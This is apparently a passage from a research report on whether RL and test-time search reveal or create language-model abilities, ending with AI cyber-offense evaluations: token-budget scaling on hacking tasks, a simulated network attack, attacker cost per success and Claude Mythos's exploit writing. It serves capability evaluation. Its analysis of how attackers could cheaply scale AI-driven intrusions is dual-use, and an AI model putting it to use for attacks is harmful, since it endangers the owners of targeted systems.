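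| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@128 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 52.5% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, after RL | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 57.1% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 19.8% | 38.6% | 50.2% | 58.1% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, after RL | 28.3% | 50.1% | 57.4% | 60.6% | 66.8% |

RL nearly doubled the smaller model's success rate on a single attempt, but the advantage had vanished by 256 attempts. This is probably partly because RL makes a model's answers more alike. Across 16 answers to the same problem, the smaller base model averaged 15.6 different openings, and the RL-trained version averaged 3.2.

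The right-hand column probably overstates the base models' ability somewhat. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and the test checks only the final answer. Random guessing would get a given problem right at least once in 256 attempts about 23% of the time. A base model's answers vary more than a fine-tuned model's when it doesn't solve the problem, which gives it more chances to be right by luck, so some of its successes at k = 256 may not come from correct reasoning.

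Still, there is a good reason to expect ordinary RL to struggle with problems that the base model never solves. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain it using GRPO, a common RL method. GRPO samples a group of attempts at each problem and compares each attempt's reward rᵢ with the group's average r̄:

advantageᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + ε)

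σ is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The training procedure makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every attempt fails, every reward is zero, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. At a success rate of 2%, about 85% of groups of eight attempts contain no success.

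Two groups responded to Yue and colleagues by trying to get past this limit. ProRL, a 2025 project by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, trained for longer and reported gains on synthetic reasoning tasks that base models did poorly on. Cai and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model before RL. In each of three rounds, they sampled up to 256 attempts per problem, picked 20 problems that the model could barely solve or narrowly failed to solve, and fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to them. They then applied RL to problems chosen for their difficulty to the current model.

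They tested five starting models with seven or eight billion weights on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500, a set of 500 easier competition problems. On average, their method raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. Counting each model separately, there were 538 cases in which a starting model failed all 256 attempts at a problem, and the trained model solved 226 of them. In 38 other cases, the starting model solved a problem that the trained model did not.

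The teacher's solutions may have supplied the missing ideas, but the low starting scores are a bigger complication. On two AIME problem sets with 60 problems in total, Cai and colleagues measured a pass@256 of about 18% for their starting Qwen3-8B and about 42% after training. Zhang, Lu and colleagues measured about 64% on the same problems for the smaller Qwen3-4B base model. Differences in prompts, sampling settings or answer length probably account for much of this gap. If so, the starting model could already have solved many of the "unsolved" problems, and part of the improvement came from compensating for a poor test setup.

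The effects of ordinary RL also varied widely around the average of −0.5. It raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7% and lowered Llama-3.1-8B's on MATH500 from 73.6% to 55.4%. The experiment is fairly good evidence against RL having one fixed effect on what a model can solve, but weaker evidence that this particular method adds new abilities.

### What RL changes in the answers

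Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, examined the internals of small Qwen2.5 models during RL on mathematics. Their reward required the correct number in a particular format, so they scored every answer both with and without the format requirement. In a short RL run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of answers that were both correct and properly formatted rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, while the share with the correct number in any format rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%. Most of the measured gain came from learning to format answers that the model could already work out.

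The researchers also used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into simpler features, to find which features RL had strengthened. These mostly related to operators, line breaks and the boundaries between steps. Adding them directly to the base model's activity raised its strict score to 19.2%, about the same as after RL.

They then took 29 grade-school problems that a mathematical Qwen2.5 base model of the same size got wrong when it always chose its most likely next token, but got right after RL. When they sampled the base model 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29. That result favours the view that RL reveals abilities, but the base model already succeeded in 23.5% of single attempts at these problems, so RL only had to make a fairly common success more reliable.

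Training for another 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate had a larger effect, bringing the format-independent score to 40.8%, compared with 30.0% for the base model. The size of the gain is uncertain because the test was small. In a similar measurement, the 95% interval around a score of 27.5% ran from about 20% to 36%. Du and colleagues interpret the gain as a modest improvement in reasoning.

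Their comparison with worked examples suggests that the answer also depends on how hard the task is. On the grade-school problems, a few examples in the prompt raised the base model's score from 39.6% to 74.8%, compared with 76.0% after RL. On the harder MATH-500 problems, examples raised it from 36.0% to 45.2%, while RL raised it to 61.4%. The gain from examples was therefore nearly as large as the gain from RL on the easier test, but only about a third as large on the harder one.

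Zhang, Lu and colleagues tried to find which parts of an answer account for the RL gain. They sampled answers from the base version of Qwen3-4B, but used the RL-trained version's choice wherever the two models preferred different next tokens. The base model solved 10.0% of the AIME problems in a single attempt, and the RL model solved 19.3%. The combination solved 18.4%, recovering about 90% of the gain, with only about 4% of its tokens coming from the RL model.

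Just making the base model start with "Alright", the RL model's usual first word, raised its score to 13.2%, reproducing about 35% of the gain. Simple rules for inserting "Wait", which the RL model often writes before checking its work, made the base model perform worse. In the successful answers the researchers examined, three quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording.

RL could have taught the model a lot even though few tokens changed. A chess master who corrected one move in 25 could win many games for a weak player, and choosing those moves would take all the master's skill. Similarly, the method had to run the whole RL model at every step to find which tokens to change. The combination also solved 67.5% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts, more than the RL model's 61.4%. The difference from the base model's 61.6% could be due to chance. As Zhang, Lu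 and colleagues say, none of this proves that RL created lines of reasoning the base model could never have produced.

### Models trained from scratch

With most models, nobody outside the developer knows exactly what the pretraining data covered, so an ability that seems new after fine-tuning may already have been in the base model. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training their own models, with 100 million weights each, on invented arithmetic word problems. They could set the number of operations in each problem separately from its setting, such as a zoo or a school. They counted an answer as correct only if every intermediate step was right, which rules out most lucky guesses.

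In the first experiment, pretraining used 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. The researchers then applied RL to problems of varying difficulty. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL improved pass@1 but never pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would have predicted. On problems with more than 10 operations, RL raised pass@128 by up to 42% when the training problems had 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve. Training on much easier or much harder problems helped less.

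Differences in how well pretraining covered the tasks largely reconcile the two sides. Standard mathematics and coding tests cover material common in pretraining data, so a base model can usually solve the problems with enough attempts. RL can add more on tasks that pretraining covered poorly, provided the model sometimes succeeds and so receives a useful reward.

The second experiment tested how much exposure to a new kind of story models need in pretraining before RL can extend a skill to it. In pretraining, the models saw problems of every length in one kind of story, but only the simplest, two-operation problems in a second kind. RL then used both kinds equally, at all lengths. When the second kind made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, the models did not learn to transfer the skill during RL. At 1%, they learned to solve even 20-operation problems in the second kind of story.

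The 1% figure should not be treated as a general threshold, because the experiment can't show whether the share or the absolute amount of data mattered. One per cent of 10 billion tokens is about 100 million, which would be less than a thousandth of 1% of a 15-trillion-token pretraining run. If the absolute amount is what mattered, a rare subject could easily pass the threshold in a large run without anyone noticing.

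The third experiment divided a fixed computation budget between mid-training and RL, both on problems with 11 to 14 operations. On the hardest problems, with 15 to 20 operations, mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8%. Giving RL 80% of the budget worked best on those problems, while giving RL 20% produced the best pass@1 on problems with 11 to 14 operations. The benefit of each stage depended on the other stage and on the test, so the 10.8% isn't a general measure of mid-training's contribution.

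### Frontier models and long tasks

These experiments tested small models, mostly on mathematics. The largest model had 32 billion weights, and the RL studies used none above eight billion. Frontier developers run RL for longer and on a far wider range of tasks, so the finding that short RL runs mostly teach formatting is the least likely to carry over. The finding that RL needs some initial ability in the base model seems more likely to hold, because RL has nothing to reinforce if a model of any size never succeeds. But a frontier model's pretraining covers so much that this requirement may rarely stop it from learning a dangerous task. These results can't show whether RL explains the hacking skills of a model like Claude Mythos.

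Results on agent tasks are harder to interpret. In *MobileLLM-R2*, Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained a 2.5-billion-parameter model from scratch and fine-tuned copies of it on different data. They tested the copies on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs that an agent must fix.

| Fine-tuning data | Faults repaired | Score on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Long mathematical and coding solutions | 0.0% | 90.8% |
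| Records of agents using tools | 25.4% | 30.0% |
| Both | 27.0% | 91.2% |

The agent records clearly turned failure into some success. But as with K2-Horizon, part of the gain may have come from learning to format commands correctly. Zhao and colleagues conclude that later training improves abilities the base model can already express but does not reliably supply those it lacks.

They also found an early sign of how much fine-tuning would help. During pretraining, they tracked the difference between pass@16 and pass@1, which shows how much a model can solve but not yet reliably. When this difference stopped growing, later checkpoints gained little more from fine-tuning. A developer could use a similar measure to decide when a base model needs a full dangerous-capability test, but would first have to check that the relationship holds for large models and dangerous tasks.

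On long tasks, pass@k for the whole task stops being informative. Suppose a task has 100 steps, all of which must go right, and a base model gets each step right 90% of the time. It completes the task with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about once in 38,000 attempts, and its pass@256 is below 1%. If fine-tuning raises the success rate per step to 99%, the model completes the task 37% of the time. Fine-tuning then appears to have created a new ability if we measure only the whole task, although the success rate per step shows that it made an existing ability more reliable. Real agents can notice and correct some mistakes, so the numbers would differ, but the two measurements could still lead to these different conclusions.

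RL can also take a model beyond the base model's abilities in stages. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, show that some forms of RL are mathematically the same as training a model to imitate its own successful attempts. In each round, the model can learn only from successes it already produces, but the next round starts from the improved model, which may succeed at things the original would practically never have done. After many rounds, the model may have abilities far beyond any that sampling the base model could reveal.

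The same result makes the line between training stages less important. Song and colleagues treat pretraining text, worked examples and the model's own successes as different data for one learning procedure, and mix them during training. A developer that trained a model this way might have no separate base model to test.

For short tasks with easily checked answers, the evidence is strong enough to treat a capable base model as if it already had the ability. Long agent tasks also call for protecting the training environments and agent records, because reliability over many steps may be the part an attacker can't easily reproduce. Evaluators could test this by starting a base model at several points in a long task, with all the earlier work done correctly, and measuring how often it completes the next stage. If it usually succeeds from every starting point, reliability is what it lacks. If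 it always fails at the same stage, even with good prompts and many attempts, fine-tuning probably has to teach that part.

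## What search at test time contributes

Researchers can measure the effect of search directly by switching it off and leaving the weights unchanged. One of the clearest results of this kind comes from AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, reports the finished program's rating on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. The program's rating was 5,185 with five seconds of search before each move, and 3,055 when it played the move its neural network gave the highest probability.

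Search therefore added 2,130 points. Taken literally, that gap means the version without search would win about one game in 200,000, although the tournament was far too small to test this. Two improvements to the network's design each added about 600 points.

The search works by simulating many lines of play from the current position. At each step, a simulation follows the move a with the highest value of:

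Q(a) + U(a), where U(a) is proportional to P(a) / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average evaluation of the positions that earlier simulations reached through move a, P(a) is the probability the network gives the move, and N(a) is the number of times simulations have tried it. The U term steers simulations towards moves with a high P(a), and it shrinks for each move as simulations try that move more often. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates who will win from there, and the program uses the estimate to update Q for each move along the path. When the program chooses a move to play, it favours those that simulations tried most often.

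The network therefore determines both which moves the search explores and how it rates the resulting positions. At the start of training, when the network was untrained, the program searched before every move and still played at random. Most of the 2,130 points come from the network and the search working together.

### Search in the training data

The raw network's 3,055 points also owe something to search. During training, the program played 29 million games against itself, searching before each move, and the training procedure then adjusted the network to reduce this loss:

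loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game and v is the result the network predicted. π(a) is the probability the search gave to move a, p(a) is the probability the network gave it, and the last term discourages large weights. Because the search usually chose better moves than the network alone, the network learned to immediately produce moves that it could previously find only by searching. DeepMind (2017) then used the updated network in the search, which produced stronger games for the next round.

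Silver and colleagues did not train a version without search, so the size of this contribution is unknown. They did train a network of the same design to imitate human experts. It predicted human moves more accurately than the self-taught program, which was nevertheless beating it within 24 hours of training. This suggests self-play with search produced better training data than the human games.

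Language-model developers do something similar when they sample many attempts and train a model on the successful ones. An evaluator who then tests the model without search removes only the test-time search. The weights still reflect whatever the model learned from earlier searches.

### An exchange rate from board games

If search can stand in for training, it's useful to know the price. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 small models to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board. Jones saved copies throughout training and tested a selection of them on a nine-by-nine board with search trees of 1 to 512 positions. At a fixed playing strength, ten times more training compute replaced about 15 times more test-time compute. In symbols, with strength held constant:

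test-time compute ∝ (training compute)^(−1.18)

In the other direction, ten times more search replaced about seven times more training.

The developer pays for training once, but the user pays for search on every task. Suppose one model costs $10 million to train and a larger one, trained with ten times the compute, costs $100 million. If the larger model needs $1 of search per task and the smaller one needs $15 to match it, the larger model saves money only after about 6.4 million tasks. A company with millions of customers might well choose the larger model, but an attacker with one target would choose the smaller one and pay for more search. This complicates any law based only on training compute.

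Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training and was surprised that the two traded off so evenly. Jones suggests this is because search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all of them.

The rate of 15 to 10 applies to tiny networks in a game with exact rules, and there is no reason to expect the same rate for hacking. Each trained model improved with search for a while and then levelled off, so a weak model could not reach every rating just by searching longer.

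### What each form of search requires

Go and Hex are unusually well suited to search because a program can try moves without consequences, return to any earlier position and know for certain who won. The tasks language models work on often lack one or more of these features, and different forms of search need different features.

| Form of search | What the model has to do | What the task has to allow |
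|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning | Notice and correct its own mistakes | An answer that the model can work out from what it already has |
| Many separate attempts | Succeed at least occasionally | A reliable way to recognise success, and failures that cost little |
| Tree or evolutionary search | Improve on a partial solution | A score for partial solutions, and a way to return to earlier ones |
| Long agent run | Keep track of its work and recover from errors | An environment that responds to actions and survives mistakes |

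McFadyen and colleagues show how much the task matters. They measured what models gained when a single attempt could use far more tokens than usual. They also divided the largest token budget among ten separate attempts and counted the task as solved if any attempt succeeded.

| Benchmark | Increase in tokens for one attempt | Gain, in points | Gain from dividing the largest budget among ten attempts |
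|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 18.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 2.8 |
| TerminalBench (work in a terminal) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| HealthBench (clinical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 28.3 |

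The gains in the two software rows are small partly because the starting budgets were high. The FrontierMath gain is very uncertain because it is based on only 12 problems and varied widely between models. HealthBench's flat result is more striking, since the budget grew more than 600-fold. Separate attempts produced a large gain on HealthBench, but only someone who can tell which of ten answers is good can benefit from it.

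### Fifty million tokens on cyber tasks

Cybersecurity is the dangerous field with the best evidence on long agent runs. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and Irregular each used part of their private test sets to test models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns (steps in the agent's loop). Both condensed the agent's history when it grew too long.

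Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens t:

success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(t)

Each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded them as beyond the models. As an illustration, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. The next 5.4 points would require another 50 million tokens. The gains must eventually shrink, because a success rate can't exceed 100%.

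Single runs were cheap. At AISI's limit, they cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's average cost per run ranged from under $1 for easier challenges to $20 for medium and most hard ones, and approached $100 for a few of the hardest. Evaluations become expensive because they need many tasks and several attempts at each.

Irregular proposes measuring what an attacker would have to spend:

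cost per success = total cost of all attempts / number of successes

With a very small token budget, almost every attempt fails, so the number of tokens used per success is high. That number falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular both found this pattern on their difficult challenges, and AISI suggests using the point where tokens per success are lowest to choose a test budget.

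The lowest point may be too low for estimating the limit of a model's ability, though. In AISI's illustration, if every attempt used its whole budget, the short attempts would take 40 million tokens per success and the long ones about 167 million. But short attempts would miss any task that needs a long run. An attacker who would accept any of a thousand targets might still choose short attempts, but one who wants a particular hard target would need long ones.

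### Newer models and longer runs

The newer models in these experiments kept improving at budgets where the older ones gained little, so the benefit of search depended on the model, as it did for AlphaGo Zero. AISI could not say precisely how much of the effect came from the model and how much from the scaffold, though comparing models in the same type of scaffold suggested that the ability to use a long run depends on the model. The two are hard to separate partly because of how the history is condensed. In the similar setup that McFadyen and colleagues used, the model writes its own summaries, so a better model also has better summaries to work from.

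A token limit that was ample for older models can be too low to show what newer ones can do. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the institute caps attempts at 2.5 million tokens when it tracks progress over time. The cap keeps results comparable but understates the capabilities of recent models more than those of older ones. Under this cap, GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six tasks that would take an expert more than eight hours. Without the cap, GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth on every attempt.

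By contrast, newer models tended to gain less from dividing the budget among ten separate attempts on all five benchmarks in the table, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath. The comparison covers only six models, and a model that already solves most tasks has less room to improve. Even so, the results suggest that long runs help strong models most, while repeated attempts partly make up for a model's weakness. An evaluator who tests only one kind of search could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about whether search helps stronger or weaker models more.

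The cyber results may not apply to all agent work. AISI points to METR's findings that some software tasks don't benefit in the same way, and METR found almost no gain beyond 8 million tokens when it compared coding tools.

### The Last Ones at equal budgets

The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated company network, lets evaluators see where an attack stops. AISI gave the following models up to 100 million tokens per run.

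| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 steps on average; finished in 3 of 10 runs |
| GPT-5.5 | Finished in 3 of 10 runs |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 steps on average; never finished |
| GLM-5.2, open-weight | Kept pace with Opus 4.6 to step 11, then stalled |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, open-weight | Fell short of the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

AISI found that Mythos Preview was still progressing when it ran out of tokens. A later version finished in six of ten runs. McFadyen and colleagues analysed that later version and found that its progress had nearly levelled off at a high number of steps, while Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off because it could get no further.

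At the same token limit, the choice of model made a difference of at least six steps. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* adds that GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, so slow early progress doesn't explain its later stall. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked a particular hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan. Starting it at step 12 would help distinguish between the two.

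The same number of tokens also costs different amounts with different models. A full run cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could buy about 71 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run, but the extra runs would help only if some of them got past the point where the others stalled.

Repeated runs are more likely to help a model that sometimes finishes. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3 had one success in ten attempts, on this network. If its true success rate is 10%, it would have a 61% chance of finishing at least once in nine runs, about the same as the later Mythos version has in a single run. But one success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to above 40%.

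The Last Ones probably makes repetition look more useful than it would be against a real company. It has no active defenders and does not penalize a model for setting off an alert.

A stronger model can also make search cheaper. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) estimates that the model's quickest run through Zero Energy cost $50. Zero Energy is much harder than The Last Ones, where Opus 4.6 could spend $85 and complete only half the steps.

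### Evolutionary search against simpler methods

Some of the best-known results from test-time search come from evolutionary systems such as AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. These systems keep an archive of programs, have a model change or combine them, test the new programs and keep those that score well. The same model might have done as well with many independent attempts, so an impressive result from such a system doesn't show that the evolutionary search was responsible.

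*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, a code-evolution method, with two simpler methods on nine mathematical problems that AlphaEvolve had worked on. Each method used Gemini 2.5 models and had a budget of $20 per problem. Plain random sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The other method, which showed the model a random selection of its earlier working programs, matched or beat it on six. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so the exact counts could easily change.

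How people set up the problem mattered more than the search method. On one problem, where lower values are better, earlier searches had improved a human result from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem to allow a wider class of solutions, and all three methods reached 0.3482. Expert hints in the prompt also had a large effect. ShinkaEvolve found the best known packing of circles in a square in all three runs with the hints and in one of three without them. If only one system in a comparison received the hints, the benefit of the expert's knowledge would be wrongly attributed to that system's search.

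A dollar limit can still hide differences in how methods use the model. In *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) instead counted every token, giving each method 600,000 tokens of Claude Sonnet 4.6, worth about $4, for each of 40 programming contest problems. The methods could test their programs on five public cases, and hidden cases determined the final score.

| Method | Programs tested per problem | Score |
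|---|---|---|
| Separate attempts, none revised | 96 | 1,426 |
| ShinkaEvolve, as adapted by Xu and colleagues | 27 | 1,402 |
| One long chain of revisions | 36 | 1,458 |
| Several short chains of revisions, each started afresh | 54 | 1,560 |
| FlashEvolve: short chains that usually build on the best program so far | 41 | 1,542 |

Revising programs in response to test results helped considerably, but ShinkaEvolve's archive of old programs did not. Old programs filled almost half of each prompt, so ShinkaEvolve used more tokens per new program, and it also improved less from one program to the next. Even with twice the tokens, it scored 108 points below FlashEvolve. The researchers built FlashEvolve themselves, but its distinguishing feature, starting from the best program so far, had no clear benefit over starting afresh. They also had to adapt ShinkaEvolve to their rules, so the result may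 not hold for the original system at its usual budgets.

Part of an evolutionary run may be ordinary tuning. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and adjusted only their numerical settings with a standard optimisation method. This often matched or beat the run's final result. In those cases, the early search had already found a useful structure, and a much simpler tool could have replaced the later search.

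These studies support crediting the model, the automatic tests and the formulation of the problem before crediting an elaborate search algorithm. They also suggest that controlling access to a particular evolutionary system would achieve little, since simple loops do about as well.

### Where search can replace a stronger model

Search is most likely to make up for a weaker model when its attempts can be checked easily and accurately. The small AlphaCode model described earlier could beat one 30 times larger because programs that run test cases can sort through a million attempts, which no human could do.

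Errors in checking quickly reduce this advantage. Suppose each attempt is correct with probability p, and the checker accepts every correct attempt but also accepts a fraction f of the wrong ones. The share of accepted attempts that are correct is:

p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

A model that gets only 1% of attempts right can still find a correct answer if it makes enough attempts and has a perfect checker. If the checker wrongly accepts 10% of bad attempts, only about 9% of accepted attempts are correct, however many the system makes. With the same checker, a stronger model that gets 20% of attempts right would have 71% of its accepted attempts correct. For the weaker model to reach 90%, the checker could accept only about one in 900 wrong attempts. Majority voting doesn't need a checker, but it works only if the model gives the correct answer more often than any single wrong one.

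Many hacking tasks have a nearly perfect checker, because an attacker can see whether an exploit gave access to the target. It was therefore fairly realistic for AISI to tell models when they had succeeded in its high-budget cyber tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when models were told whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 points when they weren't.

Gideoni and colleagues used several search methods to look for better scaffolds for mathematics problems, but tested each candidate only three times. With so little testing, the searches tended to select scaffolds that had scored well by luck, and these all did worse than a simple majority vote on new problems.

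Much of biology lacks a quick and accurate check, so search should help less there. HealthBench offers some indirect support. Doctors wrote its scoring rules, which a model working alone can't apply to its own answers. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last answer instead of the best, results fell more on HealthBench than on any other benchmark, because models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. In a small pilot, a second model that picked among the answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks, so the need for an outside checker may shrink as models become better judges.

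HealthBench tests clinical conversations, however, so it can't show how search affects laboratory work. Its flat token curve could also reflect the scaffold, the grading or missing knowledge. Biologists can check some steps on a computer, for example by predicting a molecule's properties, but a wrong prediction can cause the search to accept a bad attempt. Other steps require a slow experiment, so the quality of each attempt matters more than the number of attempts. That quality depends on the model's knowledge and on what its tools can look up, which fits the benefit of web browsing in the gpt-oss biology tests.

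## One disputed case: the cyber capabilities of Claude Mythos

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it withheld from general release largely because of its skill at hacking. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic first gave access to selected companies and open-source developers so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. Outsiders soon disagreed about where the skill came from, and some doubted that it depended on this particular model.

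*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's own tests. Mythos Preview found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also wrote exploits, programs or inputs that use a flaw to make software do something it should prevent. The older Claude Opus 4.6 had produced working exploits for flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic turned that experiment into a benchmark, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

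Almost all of those 181 exploits used the same two flaws, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Each attempt started from one of 50 groups of crashes, with five attempts per group and without some of the browser's usual defences. Mythos Preview could exploit four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit one, and not reliably. The comparison of 181 exploits with two therefore mostly measures reliability, and the comparison of four flaws with one is a better guide to the range of flaws each model could exploit.

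Anthropic used the same simple scaffold as in its earlier bug-hunting exercises. The model first rated each file in a project from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. Separate copies then worked on different files, starting with the highest-rated. Each copy could read the code, run the program and test suspected flaws. A final copy checked the reports and discarded minor ones. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

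Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Claude Mythos to have these cyber skills, and that they followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. A rival explanation, offered as speculation, is that Anthropic used reinforcement learning on hacking tasks. AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing software flaws, argues that the system around a model matters more than the model.

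The disagreement about RL is over which stage of training gave the model the skill. AISLE's argument is about whether finding flaws requires this model and whether the model is the hardest part to obtain. AISLE could be right about both, whichever stage produced the skill.

### General improvement or training on attacks

Anthropic's statement deserves some weight because the company knows what it trained the model on. But the word "explicitly" doesn't rule out relevant training, since developers could include security repairs or hacking puzzles among thousands of coding tasks without thinking of them as training for attacks. Anthropic describes the later training only in very general terms and doesn't list the RL tasks. The company attributes the recent acceleration in its models' overall progress to specific advances by human researchers, but it keeps the details secret, so outsiders can't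 tell which stage of training those advances improved.

One argument for RL as the source is that hacking suits it well. There is plenty of software to practise on, and a program can check whether an attack worked. Anthropic already had the necessary tools and isolated environments from training coding agents, and a good coding model would succeed often enough at first for RL to have something to reinforce. Mythos Preview also improved much more at hacking than at most other things, which seems consistent with Anthropic having targeted hacking in training but isn't evidence that it did.

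A sudden jump on an exploit-writing benchmark could also come from a moderate, general gain in reliability. Writing an exploit takes many steps, and as in the earlier 100-step example, a modest rise in the success rate per step can turn near-certain failure into frequent success.

Tests by the security company XBOW provide indirect evidence on the question. Mythos Preview did much better than GPT-5.5 at finding website flaws when both had to work from source code without probing the live site, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a review by a writer with a background in penetration testing (attacking systems with permission to find their weaknesses). The review takes this as support for Anthropic's account, because the advantage lies in understanding code. The result fits that account, but RL on finding flaws in source code would probably produce the same advantage.

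Even if Anthropic is right, "general improvement" does not identify a training stage, because better coding could come from pretraining, RL on ordinary programming tasks, or both. Whether hacking skill requires training on hacking tasks matters most for prevention. If ordinary coding practice is enough, a developer can't avoid the skill by leaving hacking tasks out. If hacking tasks are necessary, a developer could leave them out, but a competitor with a good open base model could gain the skill by building similar tasks.

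### Small models and isolated code

AISLE's founder and chief scientist, Stanislav Fort, tested how much of Anthropic's showcase other models could reproduce. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he describes giving each of eight small or inexpensive models the one function that contained a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, along with an explanation of where the function's input came from. All eight found the flaw. The smallest, GPT-OSS-20B, uses only 3.6 billion of its weights for each token.

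The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was much harder because it depends on several conditions at once. Only GPT-OSS-120B explained it completely, and Kimi K2 explained part of it. Qwen3 32B, which had assessed the FreeBSD flaw well, concluded that the OpenBSD code was secure. The prompt had also given the models a substantial hint by naming the behaviour they needed to consider.

After Fort published these results, a reader pointed out that GPT-OSS-20B still reported the FreeBSD flaw in the patched code. Fort then ran six models three times each on the unpatched and patched versions of the function. The models found the flaw in all 18 runs on the unpatched version, but in 12 of the 18 runs on the patched version they also reported a flaw. Only GPT-OSS-120B was right in all six of its runs.

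A scanner with that false-alarm rate would be nearly useless on its own. If one function in 1,000 had a serious flaw and the models wrongly flagged two thirds of the others, only about one alarm in 670 would be correct. The rate should be lower on ordinary code, because repaired functions look more suspicious than most. Still, finding the flaw in all 18 vulnerable samples is much less impressive when the same models also flagged most of the safe ones.

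### Whether a scaffold can isolate the code

Giving a model the right function removes the need to search a large codebase, removes other suspicious-looking code that might distract the model, and suggests that there is something to find. Fort acknowledges that the results are therefore an upper limit on what these models would do in a fully autonomous scan. But Fort argues that a well-designed scaffold narrows the search in the same way, as Anthropic's own scaffold does when it assigns each copy of the model a file.

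The reply is right about location. A scaffold can give the model every file or function in turn, so nobody needs to know beforehand which one matters. Hints are more of a problem, because nobody can tailor a hint to a flaw that hasn't been found. A scaffold could prompt the model to check every function for every common type of mistake, but that would cost more and produce more false alarms.

Fort's *System Over Model* tests the argument better, using a deliberately simple scanner. A cheap model writes a briefing on each file, a second request looks for flaws, and several rounds of review discard doubtful findings. The scanner can search the project for text but can't run any code. This test and the earlier one had three models in common, so those models' results give a rough idea of what the scaffold changed.

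| Model | Found the flaw, function only | False alarms after repair, function only | Found the flaw, scanner on whole file | False alarms after repair, scanner on whole file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

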